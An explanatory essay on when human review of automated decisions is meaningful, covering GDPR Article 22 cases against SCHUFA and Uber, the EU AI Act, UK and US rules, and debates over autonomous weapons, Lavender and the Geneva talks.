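Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision about a person, software alone produced it, and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan may not, but it can affect someone just as much, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A film recommendation would not normally meet the third condition.

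If a decision meets all three conditions, the organisation may make it only under an exception for consent, contracts or legal authorisation. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects, which matters because many people never learn that software decided their case.

People keep the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision under every exception, but if the exception is a law, that law has to provide those rights. The organisation must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. The preamble also mentions an explanation of the particular decision, which the article does not, and says that such decisions should not concern children.

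The GDPR doesn't define "solely". Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, quoted by Zwenneblog (2022), says a decision isn't solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making it final. Symbolic involvement doesn't count.

Oddly, this threshold gives a claimant the right to contest a suspension under Article 22 if the official never opened her file, but not if the official studied it carefully and still made a mistake. She may be able to appeal the mistake under benefits law. To use the Article 22 right, she first has to find out that the official never opened the file.

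### When the score is the decision

Two companies could try to escape Article 22 by splitting a decision so that one calculates a score, the other acts on it, and each says the other is responsible. The CJEU dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual lending decisions.

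The Court held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise OQ couldn't get a proper explanation. The agency wouldn't have to give one, because it had supposedly decided nothing, and the lender usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. By this reasoning, a bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign the refusals.

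The ruling depends on a finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The Court took this finding from the German court that referred the case, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and set no percentage threshold. How the ruling applies is less clear when one department of an agency scores claimants and another suspends them, because the gap in protection that worried the Court arose between separate companies.

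A high refusal rate can also be misleading, because it doesn't show how many applicants the bank would have refused without the score. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If loan officers who couldn't see the scores would have refused 950 of them anyway, the score made little difference. If they would have refused only 500, the score changed the outcome in hundreds of cases.

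### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber's defence in Amsterdam was simpler. It claimed that people had made the decisions to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

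In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned a lower court's finding that people were involved, the barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports. It held that three of the account closures were solely automated. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had let these drivers respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber hadn't shown that the review in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court found no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account.

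The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. Nobody disputed the interview, and the court thought it made real human involvement plausible. Article 22 doesn't require an interview, and a reviewer could study a file thoroughly without one. But an interview is hard to conduct without a person, and it can give the reviewer information that the software lacks.

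Uber failed because it couldn't show what the Kraków staff had contributed, so the court didn't have to find that they read nothing. The court also refused to let Uber use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The drivers didn't get their information quickly, and in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

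### The fine of €824,990,000

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case where it found no human involvement. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the investigation to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights league took the complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL, and the AP handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

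The AP and Uber disagree about what the software did, especially in cases of low ratings. Uber's replies are from Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

| Reason for deactivation | What the AP found | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as needless detours | Software suspended accounts temporarily | Suspensions were usually brief, and a person reviewed any permanent closure |
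| Low customer ratings | Software suspended accounts temporarily, and closed some permanently if ratings stayed low | Uber never automated permanent closures |

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying it "no longer" closed accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. But "no longer" is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence against Uber's outright denial.

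Uber also broke its duty to inform drivers, according to the AP. Under Article 13, a company that collects people's data must tell them about such automated decisions, including the logic and the consequences. A driver who doesn't know that software closed his account is unlikely to ask for a person to review the decision. The AP had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, after the same French complaint.

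Uber calls the new fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If those were the only people affected, the fine would be about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not as a sum per driver.

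Uber has stopped the practices that the AP objected to and has appealed. As of early October 2026, there was no final court decision. If Uber can show that people reviewed the permanent closures, the judges may have to decide whether that review was more than symbolic. For the temporary suspensions, a later review by a person wouldn't change who made the first decision, but Uber can argue that a few hours offline isn't a significant effect. The AP can reply that the driver earns nothing from Uber in the meantime. The AP's position seems stronger for a suspension of several days than for one of ten minutes.

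In another case, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. One low fare is unlikely to affect a driver significantly, but thousands of fares determine his income. A victory for the foundation could extend Article 22 much further. No company could have a person consider every fare, so Uber might have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it pays drivers.

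### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies or not depending on whether a person took part in a particular decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who gets public benefits.

Suppose the benefits agency's software suspends claimants automatically while an official monitors it and can halt the whole batch. This might satisfy Article 14, but the suspensions would still be solely automated under Article 22 because nobody takes part in the individual decisions. The agency would therefore need an exception. Conversely, if an official considered every file properly, the decisions would fall outside Article 22, but the arrangement might still fail Article 14 if the official had no way to see that the software was malfunctioning.

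Under Article 14, the supplier has to design the system so that the overseer can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a watch list, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

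Crick values Article 14 because it describes what oversight consists of, instead of treating a person as either present or absent. That is an improvement, but most of its list concerns what an overseer can do. An official can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong score, as the clinicians in the knee MRI study did without noticing.

The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use and report the problem if the system appears to create a serious risk. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must generally tell people when such a system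 makes or helps to make decisions about them. This last duty applies even if a person makes the final decision, so it covers claimants whom Article 22 leaves out.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

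That law left Article 22 unchanged. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the article in a separate bill. The new text would say directly when solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. A lender, for example, would no longer lose the exception just because it could employ loan officers. The amendment does not appear to have become law by autumn 2026.

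### Looser rules in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D for decisions from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A British lender that uses no sensitive data can now let software refuse applicants without relying on consent, a contract or a special law. The lender must still tell them about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention.

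Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. On that reading, a weekly audit of rejected applicants wouldn't count as meaningful involvement.

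One advantage of Britain's looser rules is that they give companies less reason to hire someone just to click "approve". In the EU, a company may need a human reviewer to make a decision lawful, while a British company can often admit that software decided and provide the safeguards. But those safeguards mainly help people who know about them and have time to complain, whereas the EU prohibition also protects people who don't.

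Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in November 2025 that the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reports. The Information Commissioner's Office was less alarmed, saying that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

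The Joint Committee on Human Rights largely sided with the critics. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, it calls for an AI bill and a new regulator, and argues that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the MPs also want stronger safeguards for automated decisions.

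The committee's demand that reviewers be independent as well as informed is strict. A reviewer could take other factors into account by checking payslips as well as the score, but still start by assuming the score is right. The committee's recommendations aren't law. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*.

### A clinician must decide

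The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some rules for particular fields are more specific about who must decide and what they must consider. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

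Unlike Article 22, the law specifies the reviewer's profession and the material to consider. It also allows software to approve treatment by itself, so patients don't have to wait for a clinician to confirm an approval. This seems sensible, although wrong approvals can also harm patients or raise premiums.

Review by a licensed doctor can still be a formality. In 2023, journalists at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that it used a simple code-matching system, not AI, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients sued, and some could still face bills they had expected the insurer to pay.

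In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, families of patients allege that the insurer cut off care after hospital stays using nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need such care. UnitedHealth says that the program is only a guide and that physicians make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The judge did not find that the allegations were true. The surviving claims depend on the insurance documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so an insurer that promised less might face less legal risk.

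### Evidence of involvement

The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies, a duty the CJEU restated in the SCHUFA case. A company that says a person was involved in a decision therefore needs evidence. In the United States, patients usually have to get the insurer's records through the courts before they can prove that no person was involved.

Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect. An average of 1.2 seconds rules out reading a medical file, but a longer average is much weaker evidence that anyone read it. Suppose a reviewer clicks through 90 cases in two seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of another 10. Her average is just over a minute, although 90 people got no real review. Recorded times can also include breaks when she left a file open. The company should disclose the full range of times and how long it takes to read a typical file, since some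 checks need less time than others. Two seconds may be enough to see that someone has submitted the same invoice twice.

Override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose software is wrong about 20 of 1,000 claims. One reviewer overturns 10 of the wrong decisions, while another overturns 10 decisions at random, probably all of them correct. Both have an override rate of 1 per cent. A reviewer with a rate of zero may be ignoring the files, or the software may make few mistakes.

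The reversal rate on appeal can also mislead. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those reversals are a good reason to investigate the other 9,980 refusals, but they don't prove that nine in ten of those were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

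Written authority to depart from the software proves little by itself. Uber's staff had protocols requiring them to look at other facts, and the court still wasn't persuaded. How an employer treats staff who use their authority is more informative. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined employees who departed from the program's predictions. If that is true, those employees had no real authority to do so. Requiring a supervisor's approval is weaker evidence that staff lack authority, since the Allegheny screeners often overrode faulty scores despite such a requirement.

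An organisation could test whether its reviewers contribute anything. Suppose the benefits agency prepares 200 files, each with a payslip that clearly disproves an overpayment, and gives half a high fraud score and half a low one. If reviewers suspend 90 of the 100 claimants with high scores and 5 of the 100 with low scores, the payslip has almost no effect. The test would also help answer the question in the SCHUFA case, because it separates the influence of the score from the strength of the evidence.

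Even a good result wouldn't prove that anyone considered a particular driver's case. For that, a court needs a record from the time of the decision showing what the reviewer looked at and why she agreed with the software. But reviewers can paste standard reasons into the record, and a company can read every driver the same script over the phone. The record is more convincing if it contains something the reviewer couldn't have copied from the software, such as the driver's explanation for a detour and how the reviewer checked it.

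## Can people control weapons that choose their own targets?

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. But no treaty specifies how much of this a person must do when a weapon chooses its own target. The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act don't cover the decision to kill someone in war, because the Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

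### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Because this definition depends on what the weapon does, it covers some machines that use no artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives onto the source. A far more sophisticated drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot chooses each target remotely. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

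The definition is harder to apply when people help choose the target. A Group of Governmental Experts worked on this problem for three years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Under their draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon could count as autonomous even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets.

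In September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final text, the chair said that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a class of targets. Planners who send a weapon against one tank column they have been watching have chosen the targets themselves, but if they set it to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon chooses which tanks to attack.

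Software that recommends targets doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack. An analyst might receive a list of suspected fighters with a score beside each name, much as a benefits official receives a list of suspected frauds. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to this software, even if the analyst did very little before approving a name.

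### Three standards

Article 36 originally demanded meaningful human control over each attack. The United States uses a looser phrase. Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Defense Department policy revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the Geneva talks in 2018, the US delegation explained that the appropriate level varies with the situation and that judgment doesn't have to mean manual control of the weapon.

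The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, first for development and then for use in the field. It exempts some weapons from these approvals, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so another program can't supply the operator's assessment.

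Flexibility matters when there is little time to act. If a missile will hit a ship in 15 seconds, requiring a sailor to approve each defensive shot could get the crew killed. But a standard as vague as "appropriate" gives outsiders little to check, and the department can rewrite its own policy. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, and the department had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

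Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes restricting the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. This would exclude buildings such as schools, which become military targets only while soldiers are using them. The ICRC would also limit how long, how widely and in what situations these weapons operate, and require people to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

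The distinction between people and objects makes practical sense. A tank stays recognizable as a tank, but a soldier's legal status can change in a second if he drops his rifle or collapses from a wound. A farmer carrying a gun to protect his goats may never have been a fighter. Still, tanks have crews, so the proposal would not stop machines from selecting targets with people inside.

The standards give different answers in these three cases:

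| Case | Meaningful control over each attack | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone hunts for warship radars over open sea for an hour | Forbidden unless a person controls each attack | Possible after senior approval | Possible within limits on area, time and number of attacks |
| A drone hunts for armed men in a town | Forbidden unless a person controls each attack | Not banned outright | Forbidden |
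| Software lists suspected fighters and an officer approves each strike | Allowed only if the officer understands why each person is a target | Not an autonomous weapon | Outside both bans |

### Where control lies

Asaro and the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof disagree about when people exercise control. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Asaro (2012) compares the decision to kill with the judgment of a court. He argues that a person has to consider the particular situation before taking a life, and that nobody may delegate this to an automatic process. On this view, careful planning can't replace a human decision about a vehicle that the weapon finds the next day.

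Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that armed forces already divide control over ordinary weapons among many people. A fighter pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that other people supplied, unable to see the target or check what it is. Most of the control lies with the commander who set the objective, the analysts who studied the building, the specialists who estimated the blast and the lawyers who advised on the strike. Ekelhof would therefore examine the whole targeting process instead of only the last person in it.

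Asaro's view would rule out the radar-hunting drone over the sea unless someone approved each dive. Ekelhof's could permit it if the process gave people enough control over where it flew and what it could hit. Her description of military practice is convincing, and it shows why a person's approval can add very little control. But the planners of the pilot's strike knew which building the bomb would hit. With an autonomous weapon, the same staff may know only what kind of object it will attack, so equally careful planning gives them less control.

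How much control people keep depends on the limits they set. Suppose planners clear a weapon to attack missile launchers in an empty valley, and lorries that its sensors would mistake for launchers drive in at random, once an hour on average. If the weapon searches for 15 minutes, the chance that at least one such lorry arrives is about 22 per cent. Over eight hours, it is above 99.9 per cent. This is a strong argument for the Red Cross's limits on time and area. Those limits could make anticipatory oversight meaningful in the valley, though they wouldn't satisfy Asaro.

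Spreading control across a process can also make tracing fail. The analyst may know the valley and the engineer may know the sensor, without anyone knowing that lorries there look like launchers on that sensor.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. Their main allegations were:

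- Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects in the first weeks of the war.
- Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the program right about 90 per cent of the time, after which the army approved wide use of its lists.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.
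- For a junior militant, the army at times accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definition and the army's own rules. It also rejected the claim that its policy was to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The army therefore acknowledges that the database exists, but the 37,000 names, the error rate and the 20 seconds remain allegations.

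If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. This figure doesn't measure how many people were wrongly killed, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list and the officers said the threshold for inclusion changed over time. Confirming that a target is male would catch a mistake only when the program had marked a woman, so a man marked because his militant brother had given him an old phone would pass the check.

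On this account, each strike had a human in the loop because an officer had to approve it. But the officer had no meaningful control, since the approval hardly depended on the most important fact, whether the man was a fighter. Officers described a procedure that didn't require them to look for evidence contradicting the program, so automation bias isn't the main explanation, as it would be if they had overlooked such evidence.

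There would not necessarily be a responsibility gap either, because the commanders who allegedly accepted a 10 per cent error rate and set the number of civilian deaths they would tolerate could answer for both. Responsibility would remain traceable even though the decisions would fail tracking.

But if the military's description is right, analysts with independent intelligence and enough time could keep the same database under meaningful control. A radar-hunting drone over an empty stretch of sea might also be under better control than the officers say Lavender was, even if nobody approves its attacks.

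### Is killing by machine wrong in itself?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises an objection to these systems that, unlike many others, better sensors or more reviewers couldn't remove. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argues that even enemies in war owe each other a minimum of respect, which requires whoever kills to recognise the other as a person. A machine can't do that, he says, so sending one to kill treats the enemy like vermin. Pope Francis took a similar position in June 2024, when he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) also objects that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment.

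One objection to the argument from respect is that much killing in war is already impersonal. An artillery crew that shells a map square doesn't consider anyone in it individually. Sparrow could answer that the crew has at least decided to attack the people there, but so has a commander who launches an autonomous weapon against a unit she has identified. The argument therefore depends on the same question that divides Asaro and Ekelhof. It is persuasive against a drone that spends days hunting anyone who fits a profile, but much weaker against a weapon sent to attack a group that a commander has just chosen.

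The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that autonomous weapons might eventually spare civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, and that it doesn't act out of panic or revenge. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Arkin has also designed an "ethical governor", a component that would block any attack that broke preprogrammed rules. He doesn't claim that current robots are good enough, and has supported a moratorium until they outperform soldiers.

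He compares robots with frightened soldiers but not with the pilots of remotely controlled drones, who are also out of danger and can have the same cameras, so the robot's advantage over them is smaller. A robot won't seek revenge, but it may carry out the orders of someone who does. Soldiers, by contrast, sometimes refuse unlawful orders, much as the human agents in Köbis's dice experiments often refused to cheat.

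Total civilian deaths depend on the number of attacks as well as the accuracy of each one. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and kills 40 civilians. New weapons halve the deaths per strike but are so cheap that the army makes 300 strikes, killing 60 civilians. Arkin could fairly reply that the army should keep the better weapons and limit its strikes.

Armed forces publish too little for outsiders to test his prediction. If it came true, a complete ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and supporters of Sparrow's argument would have to explain why respect for combatants justified them. The Red Cross's proposal would keep some of the benefit by allowing precise weapons against military equipment. But it would still rule out any weapons that could save lives by distinguishing fighters from civilians better than soldiers do.

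### What states agreed in Geneva

The experts' text of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The draft under discussion in March had called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". At a preparatory meeting a week after the experts adopted their report, the chair spoke of "control and human judgment", as Türkiye's delegate had, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That word order leaves it unclear whether "human" also describes the control.

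According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the agreed phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control. Russia said that each state should choose its own methods of control. These positions don't bind other governments, but the phrase was evidently broad enough to allow them. It is easily compatible with Ekelhof's view, but offers little support for Asaro's demand for a decision before each attack.

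Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others also had references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations removed. Russia and the United States deleted a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack, according to IANS's summary of a *Washington Post* report. That requirement would have covered the kind of approval the Lavender officers described, although a 20-second check might have satisfied it. The text still reflects some of the Red Cross's concern about unpredictable weapons. The chair said that it requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

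The treaty's member states then met for their Seventh Review Conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). All 128 member states have to agree, so any one could have blocked the proposal.

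Countries at UN talks agreed on a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument, and experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. *The Guardian* reported that Russia obstructed the talks from the first day, while diplomats credited the US delegation with looking for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. It also reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement.

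Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The result goes further than that of the previous Review Conference, in 2021, which Human Rights Watch said had offered only ten days of talks to consider proposals. But the consensus rule remains, so a state that opposes binding rules can block them again in 2028.

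Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would probably get stronger rules, but they might lose the states whose weapons matter most. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

Without a treaty, limits on military AI depend partly on what suppliers agree to sell. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use the language models of Anthropic, an AI company, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be important for defence. The department said it had no interest in either use, but that a company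 shouldn't dictate how the military operates.

In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The government has a point about authority, because voters can't remove a company's executives. But the main US rule on autonomous weapons is a policy that the department can change without a vote in Congress. A supplier that doubts its product is safe for a particular use also has a legitimate reason to refuse to sell it for that use.

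Anthropic's restriction on weapons also doesn't cover software that recommends targets to people. The US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited by IANS. Nobody can tell from that speed alone how carefully anyone checked the targets. If 100 reviewers had worked the full 24 hours, each target could have had about 2.4 hours of one reviewer's time, but with two reviewers it would have had about three minutes.
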